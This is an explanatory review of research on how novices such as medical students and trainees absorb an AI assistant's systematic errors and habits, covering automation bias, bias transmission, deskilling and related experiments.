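# How AI assistants pass their errors and norms to the people learning from them

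## How people learn from an AI assistant, and what can go wrong

An AI assistant is a system that suggests an answer, a text or an action to a person who makes the final choice. Many novices (students, trainees and new employees still learning a task) now use one as they learn. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of graduate medical trainees in which 85.5% already used AI tools and 97.1% reported no formal instruction in AI. Researchers, mostly in medicine and psychology, have begun to study whether these learners pick up the assistant's good habits, its systematic mistakes, or its norms, meaning its standards of what counts as good, polite or proper work.

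In a simple case from a Utah law firm, a beginner accepted a bad suggestion from an AI assistant. A clerk without a law licence used ChatGPT to help draft a petition to the state's court of appeals. The petition cited *Royer v. Nelson*, with a year, volume and page number, but no such case exists. The lawyer who signed the petition had not checked the citations, and opposing counsel found the error, as the Utah Court of Appeals recounted in *Garner v. Kadince* (2025). The firm had no AI policy, and neither lawyer on the case knew that the clerk was using ChatGPT. The court ordered the signing lawyer to pay the other side's fees and donate $1,000 to a legal charity. The clerk, a recent law graduate, lost the job, according to *Law clerk fired over ChatGPT use after firm's filing used AI hallucinations* (Belanger, 2025).

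### What a model changes about learning on the job

Research on cultural learning, cited by Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, finds that learners quickly adopt the behaviour of people with a reputation for expertise. They argue that this tendency extends to machines, because people readily treat computers as social actors. As an example of how this can help learners, they point to a study of Go players, whose moves became more accurate and more creative after the program AlphaGo arrived.

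Copying is only part of how people learn. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes clinical competence as a capability that grows through repeated problem-solving and corrective feedback, and the effort of working things out helps build it. Greengrass (2026) argues in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that the conditions making learning effortful can also make it last, so good performance with help is weak evidence of learning. Beginners also learn from senior colleagues, who catch their mistakes and sometimes explain them.

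A model changes these conditions, first because it is always available. A busy supervisor often lets a trainee try before stepping in, but an assistant can supply the answer before the trainee has tried. Greengrass hypothesizes that trainees lose the most useful practice this way, since clinicians probably seek the most help with unfamiliar and ambiguous cases, which would have taught them the most.

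A model's prose also sounds equally confident whether its content is right or wrong. *How Evidence-Based Medicine Can Provide Solutions for AI's Most Common Errors*, by staff at Harvard Medical School, warns that AI tools can make a small observational study sound as persuasive as a Cochrane review, the kind of systematic review that doctors treat as a gold standard. A human mentor who is unsure tends to hesitate, which a beginner can hear. Higher accuracy does not remove the problem. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, lists "automation complacency" among the risks of clinical AI: people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, so they miss the rare errors.

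AI assistants also change the scale at which habits spread. A senior doctor with an odd habit can pass it to a few trainees a year, and those trainees will meet other seniors with different habits. A single model can advise a large part of a profession. According to Bajaj and Sakran's *What happens when medical students rely on AI*, about two-thirds of US doctors actively use one chatbot, OpenEvidence. Machine judgments also tend to be less noisy than human ones, as Glickman and Sharot note in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. This probably makes a model's errors easier to learn than random slips, because a model that errs in the same way on the same kind of case shows the learner a pattern much like a rule.

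An experiment with qualified doctors gives some reason to doubt that experience will eventually correct a beginner's errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients whom a supposed AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding, yet they generally went on trusting the labels. In a further experiment the drug had no effect, and they failed to notice that too. They may have trusted the labels partly because the advice affected the evidence they saw. When a drug works, a doctor who gives it less often to patients labelled "barely sensitive" will see fewer of them recover, which seems to confirm the label. The physicians had almost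 no clinical detail about each patient, so real practice offers more chances to notice a bad label, but real outcomes also arrive later and are less clear.

Some designers have tried to build in correction by seniors. *Introducing Caddy* describes an assistant for customer-service advisers in which an experienced supervisor checks the assistant's answers before the adviser sees them. The Utah firm nominally had a similar check, the lawyer's signature. Caddy's arrangement is safer for the customer, but it is less clear whether it is better for the adviser's education, since an adviser who sees only vetted answers gets little practice at spotting bad ones.

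### Terms for what can go wrong

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice when one would have done better alone. Greengrass divides it into omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, and commission, where bad advice displaces a correct judgment. A likely example comes from a hospital pilot that Becker's Hospital Review described in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of AI-drafted patient summaries than of physician-written ones, although the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Those inaccuracies make misplaced trust a likelier explanation for the lighter editing than better drafts.

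Bias transmission occurs when a person repeats a machine's systematic error after the machine has stopped giving advice. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, called this inheritance. Vicente and colleagues prefer "transmission", by analogy with disease, because a practice may change as it passes to a new host. In their experiment, medical students who had worked with an assistant that always misjudged one type of tissue sample went on misjudging it alone. Bias generalization occurs when the learner also applies the error to similar cases on which the machine never gave advice. Both can happen without the learner noticing. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, describe a case study in which clinicians' decisions shifted after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because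 the clinicians had intuited its criteria.

Three further terms concern skill, and they come from medical education:

- Deskilling is the loss of a skill one already had. The usual example is a group of endoscopists who found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without their AI after a period of routine use.
- Never-skilling is the failure to build a skill because the machine did the work from the start. Bell, in *Never-Skilling*, imagines a student who presents a patient's case fluently, until the supervisor asks her to put the laptop away and reason aloud, and she stalls.
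- Mis-skilling is learning a machine's errors as if they were correct practice, as when a trainee absorbs a model's unfounded association between race and disease and treats it as medical fact.

Mis-skilling and bias transmission overlap, but they differ mostly in scale. An experimenter can measure bias transmission in an afternoon, whereas mis-skilling concerns the competence someone carries into practice. Some authors use "mis-skilling" more broadly. Greengrass, for example, counts it as evidence of mis-skilling when clinicians abandon a correct first judgment after bad AI advice. That seems too broad, because it shows only that they gave way on that case, and they might well get the next one right.

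Homogenization, the last of the terms, means that the work of different people becomes more alike. Two new support agents might begin with their own ways of apologising to a customer and, after a month with the same assistant, send almost the same message. There may be nothing wrong with that message. To measure homogenization, researchers pass each text through an embedding model, which turns it into a long list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The text similarity of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors, cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which equals 1 when the directions are the same and falls towards 0 as the texts have less in common. Researchers average this score over all pairs of texts in a group to measure how alike the group's writing is. The average doesn't measure quality, and two sentences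 that differ only in the word "not" can score very high.

### Where the "skilling" terms come from, and how much evidence stands behind them

Worry about deskilling is much older than chatbots, but listing the three terms together is recent, and it isn't clear who did it first. Greengrass credits Berzin and Topol, whose short article appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2025. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) had already listed them, along with automation bias, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August. That review cites a reference for the list, so the list may have come from someone else. The fullest treatment of never-skilling is a perspective article by Ke, Jin, Ong and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in May 2026.

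These authors make more cautious claims than the wide use of their terms might suggest. Abdulnour and colleagues write that handing complex tasks to AI "can potentially" lead to the three outcomes. They also cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. That finding is relevant to automation bias, but it does not measure anyone's skill afterwards. Berzin and Topol make a stronger claim about deskilling. In the extract from *The Lancet* that Pakenham-Walsh (2025) reproduced, they see evidence of lost skill in the automated reading of electrocardiograms and radiological images, and cite the endoscopists as a stronger warning.

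There is hardly any direct evidence for never-skilling. According to Bell, Ke and colleagues present it as a risk model and acknowledge that no long-term studies of clinical trainees exist. They rely on indirect evidence, including a study in which school students who had practised with an unrestricted AI tutor scored 17% lower on a later unaided exam. Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, reads the article the same way in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*. The scattered results are also mixed. In *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, Cottingham contrasts the finding on endoscopists with a report that radiology residents made fewer errors when they read X-rays with AI. The two findings can both be true, since the residents were using AI when their performance was measured and the endoscopists were not. Laurah Turner, a medical educator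 whom Cottingham interviewed, says that no one has yet done the matched comparisons and that "we just have sparks of signal".

Sceptics fairly reply that people had similar fears about calculators. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, recall that those fears proved unfounded because schools protected the core skills and shifted their teaching towards higher-order reasoning. According to Bell, Ke and colleagues answer that someone still has to interpret a scan or a lab result, whereas a language model can go from the patient's history to the treatment plan on its own, and that trainees encounter it before they have any reasoning of their own to protect. Their argument is plausible, but AI could still turn out as calculators did. Schools preserved arithmetic by deciding when to allow calculators, and Ke and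 colleagues recommend much the same approach: "a copilot is only useful if trainees first learn how to be pilots".

Even a good study could have trouble telling lost skill from skill that never formed, because both produce a poor score when the AI is off. Greengrass proposes separating them by how quickly doctors improve with practice. People usually relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, so a deskilled doctor should improve faster than one who never had the skill. Nobody has yet tested this with clinical AI. A doctor's seniority doesn't show which problem they have, because even an experienced doctor is a novice at diseases they don't know.

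### Four questions for any case

Claims that "AI is teaching people its mistakes" usually bundle several findings that need different evidence. Four questions pull them apart.

1. Did people follow the wrong advice? Answering this takes a comparison group that does the same task alone, because people make mistakes without any help from a machine.
2. Did the error survive an unaided test, that is, a measurement of what people do once the assistant is gone? A general drop in performance is not enough. The mistakes have to fall on the cases that the machine got wrong.
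3. Did it extend to new cases? The test then has to include cases on which the machine never gave advice.
4. Did it reach other people? Many users of one assistant may make correlated errors, meaning errors on the same cases, without any of them influencing another. It is a stronger claim that someone who learned the error passed it to a colleague who never used the assistant.

The same questions apply to useful habits, with "good advice" in place of "wrong advice", and an experiment like Vicente and colleagues' that can detect a lasting error can also detect a lasting improvement. In the Utah clerk's case, the court's opinion establishes only that someone accepted a false citation, which then got past a supervising lawyer and into a court filing. Nothing in the opinion suggests that anyone else came to believe *Royer v. Nelson* was a real case, or that the clerk would have made the same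 mistake again without ChatGPT.

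## Medical students who follow wrong AI explanations

Whether novices follow wrong advice is the easiest of the four questions to test. Medical students are convenient subjects because exam cases have known answers, so a researcher can show a student a false explanation and measure the effect. Two recent experiments did this, one with errors the researchers planted and the other with errors a chatbot made on its own. Wrong explanations did harm in both experiments, but their results differ on how much correct explanations help.

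### A trial with planted errors

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not started their main clinical rotations. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, another saw a correct AI-generated explanation with each question, and the third saw a misleading one. All the explanations had a similar length and format. The misleading ones often began with accurate premises and drew a false conclusion from them, so a student could not catch them simply by spotting a false fact. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, reports these results:

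| Group | Correct answers | Mean confidence (3-point scale) | Share of wrong answers that fell on the option the misleading text promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Misleading explanations cut the odds of a correct answer (right answers per wrong answer) to about 36% of the odds without an explanation. The two-point gain from correct explanations was not statistically significant.

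Students given misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong option on about 64% of all questions (70% of the 91% they got wrong), compared with about 20% for students without explanations. Roughly 12 of those 44 extra percentage points replaced right answers, and the other 32 replaced other wrong answers. Only the 12 points are automation bias in the strict sense, but the 32 points still matter because they make students' errors correlated. Students who would have chosen different wrong options made the same mistake instead, and a study group is less likely to catch a mistake that all its members share.

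The effect also varied with how convincing the false explanation was. When the explanation was highly persuasive, 82% of the students who saw it chose the answer it promoted, compared with 18% of those given no explanation. When it was less persuasive, the figures were 42% and 23%.

Both correct and misleading explanations made students more confident. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones, but those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they could not use their confidence to decide which answers to recheck. Search engines can also have this effect. *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students* reports that students who looked up cases on Google became more accurate, but also more confident when they were wrong.

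The students in the trial probably had hardly any opinion of their own about the answers, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary study. If the questions had five options, as such exam questions commonly do, a student who guessed would get 20% right, and a quarter of the wrong guesses would land on any particular wrong option. The group without explanations had almost exactly these results. Students who already leaned towards the right answer might have resisted the misleading explanations better. Those explanations were also wrong every time, and Teng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing fully correct with fully incorrect explanations may overstate the effect in real use.

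### Explanations from a chatbot that is usually right

Real AI assistants give students a mixture of good and bad advice. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years in China's Hubei province. Each student worked through 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, the student divided 100% among five possible answers, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided the 100% again. A random draw decided whether a student saw only the chatbot's answer or the answer with an explanation. The study measured accuracy as the probability a student put on the right answer, and paid students more when their probabilities were closer to the truth. ChatGPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases. The students had scored 61.7% on their own in an earlier stage.

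When the chatbot was right, an explanation raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, an explanation lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Weighting the two by how often each happened gives the net effect:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 percentage points

The same numbers give the accuracy p at which explanations would stop helping, which is where the gain and the loss cancel out:

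6.3p = 4.9(1 − p), so p = 4.9 / 11.2 ≈ 0.44

If the effects stayed the same size, explanations would do more good than harm whenever the chatbot was right more than about 44% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the net gain would be about 5.2 points.

The 44% is a rough figure. *AI Transparency Paradox*, apparently an earlier draft of the paper, reports effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points, which would put the break-even near 52%. Combining the ends of the published confidence intervals gives a wider range, from about 19% in the most favourable case to about 62% in the least. Even 62% is below ChatGPT-4o's 73%, so the finding that explanations helped on balance looks fairly secure. The assumption that the effects stay constant as accuracy changes is shakier. Students who met an error in every other case would probably start to discount the explanations, and students with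 a nearly flawless assistant might stop reading them critically.

Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of belief. A student with no initial preference gives each of the five answers a 20% chance of being right. If the student knows that the chatbot is right 73% of the time, they should raise the recommended answer to 73%. In the model, an explanation also multiplies the weight on that answer by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. If that factor is 2, the student ends up at 84%. Because a chatbot explains right and wrong answers equally fluently, q is about the same for both, and the extra weight doesn't help the student tell whether the answer is right.

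The data fit this reasonably well. With an explanation, students changed their minds as if the chatbot were 88% accurate on the cases it got right and 79% accurate on those it got wrong. But the figures were already 84% and 76% without an explanation, so students also trusted the bare answer too much.

The 44% break-even applies only to adding an explanation, because every student in the experiment saw the chatbot's answer. A medical school can't use it to decide when to let students use a chatbot at all. The students' first answers are more useful for that question. On the cases the chatbot got wrong, about three in ten students had the right answer before they saw its advice, as implied by the separate results Khanna and colleagues give for students who started out right and those who started out wrong. After seeing the wrong advice alone, students gave the right answer an average probability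 of 14%, compared with 9% when the advice came with an explanation. Comparing a share of students with an average probability is rough, but the wrong answer itself seems to have caused most of the harm, and the explanation made it somewhat worse.

Explanations mattered most when the chatbot disagreed with the student, and they made both correct and wrong advice more persuasive. Students who began with the right answer and then got wrong advice put 35.7% on the right answer without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Among students who began with a wrong answer and got correct advice, an explanation raised the figure from 74.6% to 88.4%.

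The experiment also tested whether showing uncertainty helps. Half of the formats gave a single answer, and half gave probabilities, such as 70% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. When the chatbot was wrong, explanations reduced students' performance by 6.6 percentage points in the probability format and 3.1 in the single-answer format, and Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating the uncertainty backfired. That conclusion seems too strong, because each estimate has a standard error of more than two points and the difference between them could be chance. Students who saw probabilities also did better when the chatbot was wrong than students who saw a single answer, both with explanations (11.6% against 7.3%) and without them (18.2% against 10.4%).

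### Why the studies disagree about correct explanations

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. With 37 students answering 25 questions each, the margin of error on the difference between two of Teng's groups is at least about four percentage points. The trial found a two-point gain from correct explanations, but it could easily have missed a true gain of six.

The two experiments also made different comparisons. Khanna and colleagues compared advice with and without an explanation, whereas Teng and colleagues compared explanations with no explanation. This should have made the benefit larger in Teng's trial, because an explanation that points to the right answer gives the student both the answer and the reasons. Khanna's students put 94% on the right answer when they had both, but Teng's chose it 23% of the time.

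The stage of training cannot easily account for a gap that size. Teng's students were less advanced and may have found the correct explanations hard to follow, but they readily followed the false ones, and a student who understood nothing and trusted the AI would have scored close to 100% in the group with correct explanations. A likelier reason is that the misleading explanations promoted a particular wrong answer, while the correct ones may have explained the medicine and left the student to work out which option it supported. If that guess is right, Teng's conclusion that the harm outweighs the benefit depends a good deal on how the researchers wrote the explanations.

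Other studies support Khanna and colleagues' view that good advice is valuable. In a randomized trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than students without one. They were also more accurate than the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its errors. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports on inexperienced residents in a real clinic who diagnosed fractures with an AI that reads X-rays. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. The number of fractures they missed fell from 129 to 100.

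Together, these results suggest that correct advice probably helps novices at least somewhat. The evidence that wrong advice misleads them is stronger, because the effect appeared in both experiments, with different students and different kinds of error.

### Whether expertise protects

Older research suggests that experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. In a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read images alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists followed the wrong suggestions most readily, but very experienced ones also did worse when the suggestion was wrong. Researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere then tested whether explanations would help clinicians recognise bad AI advice, and reported in *JAMA* that the explanations helped less than regulators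 had hoped.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin disease with an AI. Participants saw medical images with the AI's prediction and a confidence level, and some also got an explanation, such as similar images (*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT).

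*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, found that a language model's plain-language explanations affected lay people most, improving their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reducing it by about 21% when it was wrong. At those rates, lay people would benefit overall only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time, compared with 44% for Khanna's students. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. Medical students who did the same task fell in between, and deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced doctors did. Xu attributes this to experts' ability to test an explanation against what they already know, whereas beginners may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

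When the chatbot in Khanna's study was wrong, explanations did the most harm to students who were good at diagnosis but unsure of themselves, whose accuracy fell from 22.4% to 10.0%. The accuracy of weak and unsure students fell only from 10.6% to 7.6%, but this is poor evidence that they resisted the explanations, because they had few right answers to lose. The dermatology study is a better test of resistance, because its experienced physicians had right answers and mostly kept them.

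The break-even calculation is more useful when done separately for these groups. Explanations help the competent but unsure students on balance only if the chatbot is right at least about 78% of the time, slightly more often than ChatGPT-4o was. For weak students who were sure of themselves, the figure is about 20%, because explanations corrected so many of their mistakes. Khanna and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and the small net loss for the competent but unsure (0.7 points) is well within the margin of error. A loss for this group is still plausible, because strong students who doubt a correct answer may abandon it when they read a fluent argument against it.

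A classroom exercise with younger students found a similar pattern in who benefits. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year students, who had not yet begun clinical placements, rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the weakest gained most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had influenced their answers, but not whether it had improved them. They had attended a lecture on AI's limitations beforehand. A standard disclaimer may do no better, judging by the title of a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Hayden's exercise had no group that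 reconsidered the case without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from further thought. The weakest students may also have gained most because they had the most room to improve.

Some evidence suggests that AI advice can make people more confident when they read medical images. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with an AI. They changed their BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, in 9.7% of readings. They changed their confidence in 19.2%, usually by raising it. The study had no second reading without AI, so rereading alone could explain part of that rise. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), radiologists were 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the advice was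 labelled as coming from an AI instead of a human. The difference was only 0.06 points for physicians from other specialties.

Some comparisons find no clear advantage for more experienced people. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared radiography students with qualified radiographers. The radiographers were more accurate in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the qualified group included new graduates. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Clinicians still in training relied on the AI differently from those who had finished.

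Expertise seems to protect doctors mainly when they use it before they see the AI's answer. In the dermatology study, even physicians deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first, and explanations from a language model made this worse. The physicians who kept trusting meaningless drug-sensitivity labels also fit this pattern, since they had little basis for forming their own view.

### A year of supervised use

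A study by Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, seems more encouraging. It followed 372 medical students at three Chinese universities through 12 months of clinical rotations. Supervised by senior doctors, they used software that flags abnormalities on scans and a system that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's record. The students filled in questionnaires at the start, six months and 12 months. Those who reported one standard deviation more engagement with the AI at the start also reported critical thinking about 0.24 standard deviations higher, on average, a year later.

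The statistical method, a cross-lagged panel model adjusted for age, gender and grades, tests whether earlier AI use predicts later critical thinking, holding earlier critical thinking constant. It also tests the reverse, whether good thinkers become heavier users. The link from AI use to later thinking was stronger.

Because students were not randomly assigned, the study can show that AI use and improved thinking went together and which tended to come first, but not that the AI caused the improvement. A diligent student may try every tool on the ward and also work harder at reasoning, and a good supervisor may encourage both. The statistical model can adjust only for what the researchers measured, which did not include diligence or the quality of supervision. Random assignment would have spread diligent students and good supervisors roughly evenly between heavier and lighter users. All the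 students also had access to AI, so there is no comparison group to show how much their thinking would have improved over a year of rotations without it.

Another problem is that the questionnaire scale for AI use asks how far students "critically evaluate AI diagnostic recommendations", so a student who thinks critically scores higher on AI use almost by definition. Students also rated their own critical thinking, on statements such as "I monitor my reasoning processes during diagnostic decision-making". In Teng's trial, explanations raised students' confidence by the same amount whether they helped or misled them, which is a reason to distrust such ratings. Yang and colleagues also report that 38% of the link ran through "AI literacy", the ability to understand and judge an AI's output, but their own estimates (0.142 out of 0.237) give 60%.

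How researchers define AI use could well determine what they find. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* (2026) studies "dependence", while Yang and colleagues study "participation". Its starting expectation is that more dependence goes with weaker critical thinking. Both could be right about different students, since a student who questions each suggestion may spend as many hours with the software as one who copies it.

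The 372-student study is some evidence that regular AI use need not weaken a student's reasoning, at least when a senior doctor is supervising. Yang and colleagues warn against assuming the same benefit without supervision. The study lasted far longer than any of the experiments, but it relied on questionnaires and never tested the students' diagnoses without the AI. The Teng and Khanna experiments scored answers that students gave while they could see the advice. None of these studies shows that a student retained an error, and someone who picked the promoted wrong answer in Teng's trial may have forgotten it soon afterwards.

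## Errors that stay after the AI is switched off

Vicente and colleagues also tested people without the AI, which the experiments with exam questions and chatbot explanations did not do. They invented the disease, the tissue samples and the AI, so prior knowledge could not affect the results and they could choose exactly which mistake the AI made.

### The experiment with medical students

The 86 students were in their first or third year, with an average age just under 20. They looked at images of tissue, each made of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had a condition called Lindsay syndrome. Samples with mostly dark cells were positive, and those with mostly light cells were negative. Some students got the reverse rule, so a preference for one colour could not explain the results. The experiment had three steps.

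1. Every student practised on 12 samples. Anyone who got fewer than five out of six right had to reread the instructions and practise again.
2. The students then classified 60 samples, ten each of six mixtures that ranged from 80% dark cells to 20%. Half of the students, the AI group, saw a label reading "positive" or "negative" above each sample, while the control group saw only the samples. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells, which the AI called positive. None of those ten appeared among the first ten samples, so students began with a run of correct advice.
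3. Both groups then classified 25 new samples without any labels. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells. Neither group had seen such samples before, and the rule gave no answer for them.

The students got no feedback on these 85 answers, and the researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was.

| Measure | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the type the AI got wrong, while the AI was on | 35% | 1% |
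| Errors on the same type, after the AI was off | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on all other types, while the AI was on | about 0% | 1% |
| Errors on all other types, after the AI was off | about 0% | 2% |
| Half-and-half samples given the AI's wrong label, after the AI was off | 76% | 39% |

The 35% error rate with the AI's labels shows automation bias, since students in the control group classified these samples almost perfectly alone. The 26% error rate after the labels disappeared shows bias transmission, with about three-quarters of the extra errors (25 of 34 percentage points) remaining. The answers on the half-and-half samples show bias generalization.

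The two groups differed only in whether they had worked through 60 samples with the AI. Almost all of the AI group's errors were on the type the AI had mislabelled, so tiredness or the loss of help cannot explain them. On the other types, the AI group did slightly better than the control group, which suggests that students had also learned something useful from the correct labels.

The harm was larger than the benefit here, but the balance depends on how often the AI's weak spot comes up. Of the 20 unaided samples that had a right answer, the average student in the AI group got about 1.3 wrong and the average control student about 0.35. If a share s of all cases belongs to the type that the AI gets wrong, the harm and the benefit cancel out when

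25s = 2(1 − s), so s = 2 / 27 ≈ 7%

In the unaided test, the share was 25%. A model whose systematic error affected only one case in 50 might leave its users better on average than people who had never used it, but worse on that kind of case.

The benefit is much less certain than the harm, however. The published significance tests treat every answer as independent, although each student gave several, as Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out. A simple way to see whether this matters is to assume the worst, that each student's answers were all alike, so that each group provides only 43 independent observations. The standard error of the 25-point difference would then be

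√(0.26 × 0.74 / 43 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 43) ≈ 0.07

The difference would still be more than three standard errors, as would the difference on half-and-half samples. The two-point benefit would be only about one standard error. It comes from roughly 13 wrong answers out of 645 in the control group, which a few careless students could have given.

Students who made more of the AI's errors when working alone also rated the AI as more helpful (a correlation of 0.63). Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a positive attitude to AI leads to over-reliance. But the students gave their ratings at the end, and a student who had adopted the AI's rule would have seen no mistakes in its advice, so adopting the rule could also have led students to rate the AI as more helpful.

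### The original experiments

The method came from Vicente and Matute, who had run three experiments with the same images in 2023. One, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed the bad advice. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten mislabelled samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The other two recruited members of the public from an online panel and included a test without the AI.

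In the first of these online experiments, which had 199 participants, people with the AI got 35% of the mislabelled type wrong, against 6% for the control group, who worked alone. Once the AI was off, the AI group's error rate fell to 18%, still above the control group's 5%. On the half-and-half samples, 58% of the AI group's answers agreed with the AI's mistake, compared with 43% of the control group's.

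The other online experiment, with 197 participants, reversed the order for half of them. People who started with the AI made errors on 37% of samples of the mislabelled type, and on 33% when they then worked alone. People who started alone got only 7% wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once the AI was switched on. Forty samples of successful solo practice had not visibly protected them. This result qualifies the finding that experienced doctors resist bad advice when they form their own view first. These participants knew the rule and had applied it well, but the label now appeared together with the sample, so they could read it before looking at the sample.

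Noticing the AI's mistakes did not fully protect people either. About 81% of participants in that experiment said they had detected errors in its advice. They may have noticed a few errors without realizing that the AI was always wrong about one type of sample.

People also differed widely. Among those who worked alone after using the AI, the error rate on the ten relevant samples had a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. If everyone had had the same one-in-three chance of an error on each sample, the standard deviation would have been about 15 points. Some people must have adopted the AI's rule almost completely while others ignored it, so the mean does not describe a typical user.

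Vicente and Matute considered whether some errors lingered because people were slow to start paying attention again after relying on the labels. If so, the errors should have faded during the unaided phase, but in the experiment that reversed the order, they did not fall measurably between the first five relevant samples and the last five. Slow readjustment also does not explain why people leaned in the AI's direction on half-and-half samples. It may still account for part of the drop in the other online experiment, where the error rate fell by about half once the advice stopped.

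Further tests have found the same effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a group that received no warning made the AI's mistake in 24% of unaided cases, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. Across the four experiments with an unaided test and a comparison group, about 45% to 87% of the extra errors remained after the AI was removed. These are good replications, but all four used the same kind of image and came from overlapping teams, so they provide little evidence about whether the effect would appear in a different task.

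### What the learners may have learned

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that a single change could explain both the harm and the benefit. The students' instructions amount to calling a sample positive if more than 50% of its cells are dark. The AI called samples positive at 40% dark cells and negative at 30%, so its labels perfectly fit a threshold of about 35%.

A student who absorbed the lower threshold would misclassify the 40% samples and call the half-and-half ones positive. The student would also make fewer mistakes on samples with 60% dark cells, which are positive under both rules but lie further from the lower threshold than from the original one. In the results, this would look like a benefit, even though the student was no better at judging the colours.

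If people's threshold dropped, they should find samples with 30% dark cells harder, because those samples now lie close to it. The error rates from 2023 fit this prediction. In the experiment that reversed the order, people who worked alone after using the AI got 1% of the 60% samples wrong, compared with 4% for people who had not yet used it. On the 30% samples, those who had used the AI got 5% wrong, and those who had not got almost none wrong. These differences are small, and Vicente and Matute did not test them for this purpose, but they fit a shifted threshold better than two separate lessons.

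Researchers who measure learning only by overall accuracy can miss a shift in people's threshold for giving a positive answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found no significant difference in overall accuracy between several designs of AI support. Yet people who received direct recommendations became more willing to give a positive answer between the training and test phases, while a group without AI did not. In medicine, a doctor who misses tumours can have the same total score as one who orders unnecessary biopsies.

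### A feedback loop between people and a model

Vicente and her colleagues built the error into the AI themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot studied how a model can pick up a slight human bias, enlarge it and pass it on to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as sad.

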